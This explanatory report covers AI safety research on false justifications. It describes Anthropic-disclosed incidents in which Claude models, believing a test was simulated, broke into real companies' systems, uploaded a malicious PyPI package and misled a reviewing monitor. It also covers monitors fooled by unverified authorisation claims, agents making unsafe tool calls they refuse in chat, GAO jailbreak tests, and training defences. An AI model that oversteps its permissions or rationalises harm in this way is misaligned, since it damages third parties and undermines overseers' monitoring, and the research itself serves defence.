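The spies lied to Claude deliberately, but in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models acted on a false premise that nobody had intended as a lie. The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, they had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration in a test environment built by an outside partner gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

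Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation. It revised that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating their surroundings as simulated and that they pursued the task recklessly. It also regrets relying on Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

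The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the incident, the model's chain of thought described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5, and they judged that 79% of the output came from real systems. In about 1% of its actions during the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real.

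Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief was driving the behaviour. It restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the system was real. The share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. So the belief had some influence, but the model held on to it against strong evidence and often carried on despite doubts. It had in effect given itself a justification, much as the reasoning models did by supposing that a user might be a security professional.

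Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company, but after failing to find the flag, the model came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers paused the run and asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission. It raised ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

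The researchers also changed the evidence in Opus 4.7's transcript to see what would hold it back.

| Added to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model complied when permission was refused but did not check whether it had permission. That default protects only owners who have posted a notice. It also helps attackers, who have no reason to mention that the owner objects. An agent can also become less likely to follow even a clear limit as it works. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three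 turns since.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it found milder versions of the same reasoning in training. Many training tasks use imitation websites and applications, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is usually right. In one such task, Mythos 5 noted that paying with a colleague's credit card might be misuse, then went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. A model could learn from such tasks that harm norms can be set aside in simulations, and then apply that exception when it wrongly concludes it is in one. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because Mythos 5 used a simulation to excuse reckless or dishonest acts in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and the rate fell as training went on.

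Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, and this time it was correct. These tests therefore can't establish how the newer models would behave towards a real company.

OpenAI's rule that a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise might not have prevented these incidents, because the testers had mistakenly told the models otherwise. Models can also behave this way without being given false information about internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and did not tell them to avoid using it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking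 during testing* (2026), the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute was not yet sure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the Claude model involved as Mythos 5.

### How a claim gains credibility between agents

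Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a second model. Anthropic gave the transcript to one of its monitors, a model that reviews other models' actions afterwards, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated had no good basis, but the monitor treated it as evidence that the actions were permitted.

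In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how an unverified claim of authorisation can come to look like fact as it passes between models. In an agent pipeline, one model might propose an action, a second summarise the proposal, a third store a shortened note in memory, and a fourth, the monitor, approve or refuse the action. Suppose a user says that the owner has authorised a test, and the first model records the claim as unverified. If a later model shortens the note to "authorised test", the authorisation looks established to the monitor, although nobody has checked the claim or told a new lie.

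Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company dashboard. Each monitor saw every action with each of four notes. The first note did not claim that the action was authorised. The second attributed a claim of authorisation to a planning agent and labelled it as unverified. The third claimed authorisation with no source or label, and the fourth labelled the claim as verified. The table gives approval rates for five of the eleven monitors.

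| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Mark lost | Labelled verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

The main measure is the increase in approval when the mark disappears:

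status-loss effect = P(approve | mark lost) − P(approve | marked unverified)

For Llama-3.1-8B, this difference is 54.9 percentage points (60.1% − 5.2%). Qwen2.5-3B shows almost no effect only because it ignored the mark. It approved 4.0% of the actions when the note made no claim and 99.4% when the note made a claim and said nobody had verified it.

The monitors treated a bare claim of authorisation almost exactly like one labelled "verified". But the label had no evidence behind it either, and anyone who could write the note could have added it. Such a label helps only if the monitor can trust whoever applied it.

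Removing the mark also removed the attribution to the planning agent, so either change could have raised approval. A separate test suggests that removing the word "unverified" caused most of the increase, at least for Qwen2.5-14B. That monitor approved 16% of the actions when the note called the claim unverified and 87% when it only attributed the claim to the requester.

Ordinary software components lose this information without any attacker. Hu had five models compress notes for storage in memory, and depending on the model, between 36% and 90% of the notes came out stating the authorisation as fact. Summarisers did so in 10% to 13% of cases. The losses add up, because a later agent sees only the rewritten note and cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. If each handoff independently keeps the mark with probability q, the chance that it survives n handoffs is:

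P(mark survives) = q^n

Even the most careful memory model kept the mark, intact or weakened, only about 64% of the time. At that rate, the mark would remain after three handoffs about 26% of the time (0.64³).

Hu also ran a complete pipeline with a summariser, a memory model and one of three monitors. With the mark intact, the monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions, but after the note had passed through the pipeline, they approved 57% to 81%. The mark also made the monitors reject 47% to 100% of a set of safe requests, whereas they rejected none after the pipeline. It therefore made them more likely to reject actions in general, whether or not those actions needed permission.

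Better summaries only partly solved the problem. A more capable summariser kept wording about the claim's status in 98% of notes, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorisation in the main clause and left the caveat to a short sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the claim. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorisation removed the effect in two Qwen models, increased it in a smaller Qwen model, and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu recommends storing the status in a separate data field attached to the claim, so that models cannot lose it when paraphrasing, but did not build such a system.

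Most of the monitors were small open models that could only approve or refuse, whereas a real system could also ask for proof or pass the decision to a person. However, the general effect of an unsupported claim also appeared in requests that Hu had not written. Across nine open models, adding such a claim raised average approval of harmful prompts from 15.6% to 29.8%, and of unsafe agent actions from 53.0% to 73.5%.

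In the Swiss legal study, by contrast, credentials mostly increased refusals. The difference may be due to the task. The models in that study had to answer a question, while Hu's monitors had to decide whether an action was safe and authorised, and the note appeared to settle the question of authorisation.

### Refusals that fail once tools are available

A model acting as an agent may also carry out a request that it would refuse in conversation. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each harmful request in three matched versions: an ordinary chat message, a message to a model with tools (such as one for changing a student's grade), and a more manipulative message to the model with tools. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. For instance, a call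 counted as unsafe if it left a required approval field empty or filled it with an instruction to skip approval.

The researchers counted only requests that the model had refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

This prevents a model from scoring badly just because it rarely refuses anything. The third column below shows the divergence for the ordinary tool version. The last two columns show separate results for a neutral system prompt and for one with explicit safety reminders.

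| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, all system prompts | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. Command-R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

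The more manipulative wording raised divergence in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models, so pressure from the user was not the main cause. Having tools may not be the whole cause either, because the tool versions also named specific tools, so their wording differed from the chat versions. Only a quarter of the requests used a justification or role-play, so this is mainly a study of tools, not false reasons. It is relevant here because most studies of false reasons measure what a model writes, and a model that refuses a liar in those studies might still act for the same liar once it has tools.

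The rules caught an empty approval field or an open attempt to bypass approval, but they could have missed a plausible ticket number that the model had made up. An agent that fills in its own authorisation passes a false claim to the next system, even if the user never made one.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the signal along each model's refusal direction. It was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from using any tool. The effect of safety reminders during a task also varies widely between models. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave eight jailbroken agents the same reminder before a risky step. Depending on the agent, the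 unsafe action went ahead both with and without the reminder in 1.0% to 85.7% of cases.

### The GAO's covert tests

Persistent users can also get past refusals in ordinary chatbots. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that two of the platforms produced plans for a bombing and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Investigators obtained each plan in less than 12 hours. They judged the plans feasible after doing their own research and surveillance and interviewing experts.

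All four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got round these safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, which it does not disclose. They may have invented a profession or a research project, reworded their requests or simply kept trying. The tests are therefore good evidence that a determined user could overcome the refusals of leading chatbots in early 2026, but not that false reasons were responsible.

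The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO replaced the platforms' names with letters and assigned each platform one scenario at random. A difference between two platforms could come from the scenario's subject or the tester's skill. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours, a job that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months.

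Officials from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, generally told GAO that they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms.

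## Training that judges the answer instead of the asker's intent

In most of the cases so far, a liar who got past a model's refusal received the full answer. OpenAI has tried to reduce what a liar can gain by training its models to consider what an answer would let someone do, and to leave out the dangerous part even when the request seems innocent. OpenAI introduced this method, called safe-completion training, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier method that teaches a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers.

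### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces many jailbreaks and needless refusals to two causes. Models had to respond without time to think through difficult cases, and they had to work out the rules from labelled examples instead of reading them.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. It gives this model safety-related requests and puts the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, so that the model's chain of thought cites and applies it. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Nobody has to write or label these example answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a second model that can read the policy scores the answers.

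In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wrote in a simple cipher to disguise a request for a payment method that the police could not trace. The o1 model decoded the message, reasoned that the policy forbids helping people break the law, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. In tests, o1 resisted the StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer of XSTest's safe questions. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison does not show how much deliberative alignment contributed.

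A written policy can specify how much weight a nurse's claim deserves, which is better than leaving the model to infer a condition from examples, but the model can't learn from the policy whether the claim is true. Reasoning can also produce excuses, as it did in the models that talked themselves into complying. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether safety-trained models deliberate robustly across settings.

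### Meaningful facilitation

Under deliberative alignment, OpenAI still told the model to decide between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this decision can change with the phrasing of a request. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same electrical details, needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge. Neither user had stated a purpose, so o3 complied or refused based on the intent it guessed from the phrasing.

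OpenAI, where Yuan and colleagues work, also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would amount to meaningful facilitation, meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can all count. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not targeted or highly actionable help with stealing a car.

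Judging the answer instead of the asker's intent changes the case of the shop owner in OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, who said he wanted to know which shoplifting methods to watch for. If the model may give anyone a general overview, he can get one without saying he owns a shop, and a shoplifter gains nothing by claiming to own one.

### Three kinds of answer and one reward

Safe-completion training starts much like deliberative alignment, with a model writing example answers while it can see the policy. But OpenAI now tells the model to choose among three kinds of response. It answers directly when a request is harmless. When the policy restricts a subject without ruling it out, it gives a safe completion, which is general guidance without operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly says why and suggests alternatives. A judge model discards the examples with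 unsafe answers, and OpenAI fine-tunes on the rest.

The main change comes in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score every answer:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, each from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the policy has an s of 1, a severe or definite violation has an s of 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative.

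Suppose the woman posing as a nurse asks for the toxic dose, and the policy treats that dose as dangerous to give. The scores in this table are invented to show how the reward works.

| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full, dangerous answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe general guidance, such as the signs of an overdose and where clinicians look up doses | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

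The bare refusal scores only slightly higher than the dangerous answer, and the general guidance scores at least six times as high as either. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful safe answer.

Yuan and colleagues describe safety as a constraint, but multiplying the two scores also lets a higher one partly make up for a lower one. For example, again with invented numbers, an answer with an h of 0.9 and an s of 0.7 would get a reward of 0.63, slightly more than the safe guidance. A model could therefore learn to commit small violations when they make an answer much more useful. How often this happens depends on how much the safety model lowers s for such violations.

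### Why a false reason gains less

What a liar gains depends on how far the lie changes the model's view of the request, and on how dangerous the resulting answer is:

gain from lying = (p₁ − p₀) × d

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances that the model treats the request as legitimate without and with the false reason, and d is the damage the answer could do. For simplicity, the formula assumes the liar gets nothing useful if the model doesn't treat the request as legitimate. If a lie raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.8 and the full answer has a d of 1, the gain is 0.6. If the model leaves out the operational detail and d drops to 0.1, the gain from the same lie is 0.06.

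Refusal training is meant to make the model harder to fool, which lowers p₁. But if an honest nurse and a liar send the same words, it also makes the model refuse the nurse more often. Safe-completion training lowers d instead. Telling someone a toxic dose is equally dangerous whether or not they claim to be a nurse, so the claim should have little effect on the safety score.

A stated reason could still have some effect, because both reward models read the user's message as well as the answer. If a plausible reason makes the safety model more lenient, the trained model will learn to be more lenient when given one. Hu's monitors made this kind of mistake when they approved risky actions because of a note with an unsupported claim of authorisation.

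### Results by intent

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Two thirds concerned illicit behaviour, the category that includes most dual-use requests. Each model answered every prompt four times.

The researchers compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in whether they had received refusal training or safe-completion training. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. These two also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled pair gives clearer evidence about the effect of the training method.

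A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent. It also marked each answer safe or unsafe, then rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table compares the model with safe-completion training with the other model in its pair.

| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, production pair | Helpfulness, production pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
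| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Higher |

In the controlled pair, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and slightly more helpful. This is the most relevant result for fabricated justifications, because people usually give a false reason to make a harmful request look legitimate or ambiguous. But the sample wasn't a collection of deliberate lies, so the result doesn't measure how well the method withstands a prepared, convincing story.

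The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts could have come from more informative refusals rather than more help with the harmful task, because the scale gave a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar aim by steering a model while it runs, so that it still refuses but explains why and offers something constructive.

The controlled model with safe-completion training was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations for the sake of usefulness. More generally, unsafe answers from both models with safe-completion training tended to be less harmful than those from their refusal-trained counterparts.

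The automatic grader applied OpenAI's own policy, and the new training had rewarded answers for following such a policy. The researchers therefore also asked people who had not seen the policy to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time. In the production pair, they rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful 56% of the time and o3 32% of the time. Answers that reviewers called plainly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

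### The biology case study

Biology is a hard case because most of its dangerous questions could also come from a legitimate researcher. Yuan and colleagues tested the same models on 620 prompts related to biological risk. For some prompts, a fully detailed answer could help someone cause serious harm. Others only looked dangerous, and the researchers included them to detect over-refusal.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point on the four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was substantially safer and more helpful than o3. Because the controlled pair showed no gain in safety, much of GPT-5's safety advantage may come from its other differences from o3, such as greater ability.

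GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder. Of these, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often either model gave a dangerous answer.

### Where intent still counts

Under OpenAI's policy, a model still refuses a user who says "I want to blow up this building", even if he asks only for general information that it would give anyone else. The refusal is sensible because a stated plan to kill people is good evidence of danger. A bomber can easily avoid it by not mentioning his plan, but he then gets the same general overview as everyone else, without the operational detail. Training that judges the answer therefore depends much less on the user's honesty than refusal training does.

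By 2026, OpenAI was also using evidence from outside the message. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter boundary that OpenAI trained into the model and can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Under this boundary, the model withholds most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it would normally give, so a suspected attacker gets less help than an ordinary user who sends the same words. A later section covers the reverse arrangement, verified access for experts.

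### What honest experts lose

GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question shows that the method can make a model less useful to people with legitimate purposes. The model declined to give any of the figures. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit template with the numbers left blank. For a professional preparing a legal display, who would have had all the figures from o3, this is not much better than a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the answer as an improvement, and it probably is one when the user is an unknown member of the public.

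The same problem affects the nurse. General guidance serves the parent with the open bottle very well, since he needs to call a poison line, not work out a dose. The nurse may need the exact figure, and a safe completion sends her elsewhere for it. The method still requires a choice between helping her and stopping the liar, but the choice is now how much detail to give everyone rather than whether to answer fully or refuse, so a mistake does less damage.

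The evaluation was not well suited to measuring this loss. A detailed answer that broke the policy counted as unsafe and was left out of the helpfulness average, even if the user was an honest expert who needed it. The reviewers were good at general knowledge work but did not have to be specialists in the prompt's subject. A pyrotechnician or a virologist might have judged an answer more harshly for its missing detail.

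### Harm spread over several answers

The reward applies to one answer at a time, so an attacker can ask for a dangerous procedure in pieces. Each piece may be safe enough to get a high safety score s, even though all the pieces together would score near 0. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 used this method, splitting their intrusions into small technical tasks.

OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and tools into something harmful, and it assesses cyberattack risk at the level of a whole operation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for dangerous patterns across conversations. These systems operate outside the model and are not part of safe-completion training.

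In biology, OpenAI relies partly on the difficulty of making a weapon. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so one answer that slips through matters less than a long series of them. Its monitors therefore block some help that the model might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, unless the user belongs to an organisation that OpenAI has vetted. This reasoning works less well for a request like the toxic dose, because the liar may need only a single number.

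### Disguised and persuasive requests

A model can learn the right policy and still misjudge what an answer enables. In the Wharton persuasion study, for instance, social appeals raised compliance in GPT-5 mini, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that all GPT-5 models received safe-completion training. Some of the partial answers may have been general enough for OpenAI's policy to allow, but the policy gives no reason to provide more chemistry information to a sister than to a stranger.

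The first GPT-5 models were not clearly better at resisting known jailbreaks either. For prompts about non-violent crime, the fast version of GPT-5 gave a safe answer 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. The reasoning version scored 99.5%, but o3 had already scored 98.5%, which left little room for improvement. On a separate set of difficult conversations, the fast version improved significantly on illicit behaviour, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion training.

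A model can also identify the right kind of response but fail to give it. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 often recognised only after answering that it should have limited its answer or refused.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI has kept the approach and extended it to agents. The main safety measure in the GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break the policy. Judging actions matters because a model can write a cautious message while causing harm through a tool. OpenAI reports that Astra recognised harmful tasks and avoided harmful actions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has separate sections on safe completions in conversation and by agents.

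The measure's name is a little misleading because a bare refusal counts as a safe completion. It breaks no policy, but the 2025 reward would have given it a low score. Readers therefore need a measure of over-refusal to interpret a high safe-completion rate. The system cards report both for biology.

| Model | Safe answers to severe requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Benign requests without over-refusal |
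|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

From OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, safety on dual-use requests fell by 4.4 percentage points, while the share of benign requests handled without over-refusal rose by 29.3 points. Astra was then safer on both kinds of risky request and did only about a point worse on benign ones. Improving safety therefore doesn't have to increase over-refusal at every step, although the two goals did conflict for several versions. Comparing finished models cannot show how much of the change came from safe-completion training.

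Astra's resistance to jailbreaks seems to have come mainly from a different method, robustness training, in which the model practises against such attacks. On a set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol withheld unsafe help only 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3% of the time, an improvement OpenAI attributes to this training. The older model did so badly because attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, so Astra had not merely memorised the attacks.

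Outside tests show how hard this behaviour is to score. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave Astra, with safeguards on, a set of requests that it thought a model should refuse. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The test counted answers that did not substantively address the request as refusals. SecureBio had noted with the earlier model that the answers that were not refusals varied considerably in risk, so the remaining 17.1% may include both harmless general guidance and dangerous answers.

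The trained boundary can also weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that ran without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers. Unlike earlier models given the same test, this variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have protected the public from this gap in the model's training.

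## Training models to answer the same request consistently

A false reason helps a liar only if it changes the model's answer. The liar's gain is (p₁ − p₀) × d, where p₁ − p₀ is the difference the reason makes and d is the damage the answer could do. Safe-completion training reduces d. Consistency training reduces p₁ − p₀ by teaching the model to respond to a reframed request as it does to the plain one. If it worked perfectly on the question about the toxic dose, claiming to be a nurse would help neither a liar nor a real nurse.

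To build a training pair, a developer takes a harmful request that the model refuses and adds a framing that makes the model comply, such as a story or a claimed profession. The developer then uses the model's refusal of the plain request as the target answer for the framed one. Nobody has to write target answers by hand, and if the developer's policy changes, the updated model can generate new ones.

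James Chua and other researchers introduced a version of this method in 2024 to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to jailbreaks and added a second version that works on the model's internal activations.

### Matching outputs or activations

Let x be the plain request and x′ the framed one. Before training, the model answers x, which gives the target y. Output training then adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise:

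L_output = −log π_θ(y | x′)

Here π_θ(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to the framed request. If a request has several framings, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) adds up their losses. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to give the target refusal, about 0.7 when it would give it half the time, and 4.6 when it would give it 1% of the time.

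Activation training works on the hidden states h that the model produces while reading the prompt:

L_activation = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h_θ(l, t, x′) − h_θ₀(l, t, x)‖²

The activations for the plain request come from the original weights θ₀ and stay fixed. Irpan and colleagues found that training was unstable when they matched activations at every token position, so they compared only the text that both prompts share at the end. The model learns to process the end of the framed prompt as if the framing were absent. It is never trained on a refusal, because the objective contains no answer.

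The two methods change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while activation training barely reduced the output loss.

### Jailbreaks stopped and harmless requests lost

Irpan and colleagues built their jailbreaks from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows how often two sets of jailbreaks succeeded and how often the models answered harmless requests. The last column covers harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

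| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest safe questions answered | Harmless "jailbreaks" answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, outputs | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
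| Gemma 3 27B, activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |

Output training stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks on Gemini, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Activation training led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but stopped fewer attacks. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so small differences could be chance, but the 25-point drop in the share Gemini answered is too large for that.

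A model that ignored the framing would answer a harmless request with or without it. Gemini's drop suggests that it had partly learned to treat an elaborate framing as a reason to refuse. Its training data allowed this because the target for every framed request was a refusal. The obvious remedy is to add harmless requests, both with and without the framing, and train the model to answer them helpfully. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would fix the over-refusal, but they did not test this. They also found settings that reduced the loss of helpfulness but made the model somewhat less safe.

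The wording of the copied refusals may also matter, since models often open with a stock apology. Kim and Kim found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions when the training refusals began with the apology and 60% when they ended with it. Dropping the apology and keeping only the explanation did not make the model easier to attack, with an average attack success rate on four jailbreak benchmarks of 20% without the apology and 21% with it. Kim and Kim did not study consistency training, but a developer could edit the refusals used as its targets in the same way.

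Activation training has one advantage for fiction. When a user asked Gemini to play a boastful character and then asked a harmful chemistry question, the output-trained model dropped the character and refused. The activation-trained model stayed in character without giving any useful detail, which is closer to what a novelist would want.

### Training on the model's current answers

In output training, the model copies refusals that it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches it to memorise the surface of the examples. In their method, published in May 2026, the model answers the framed request itself at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token of that answer:

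δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | earlier tokens, x′) − log π_T(y_t | earlier tokens, x)

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_T is the frozen copy. If the model gives a token a probability of 50% and the copy gives it 0.5%, δ is about 4.6, and training makes that token less likely. In one of the paper's examples, the model reasons that a request seems fine because it is fictional, then complies. The frozen copy's prompt contains no story, so the copy gives that excuse a low probability, and training can discourage the excuse as well as the harmful answer.

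Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench requests and tested them on another 100. The jailbreaks were all role-play or invented scenarios, so they resemble fabricated justifications more closely than many other attacks. Both kinds of training reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to 0–4%.

The harder test used an attacker model that had practised against each trained model separately. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. The table also gives scores for graduate-level science questions, mathematics and instruction-following.

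| Model and training | Adaptive attacks | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, copied refusals | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, current answers | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, copied refusals | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, current answers | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
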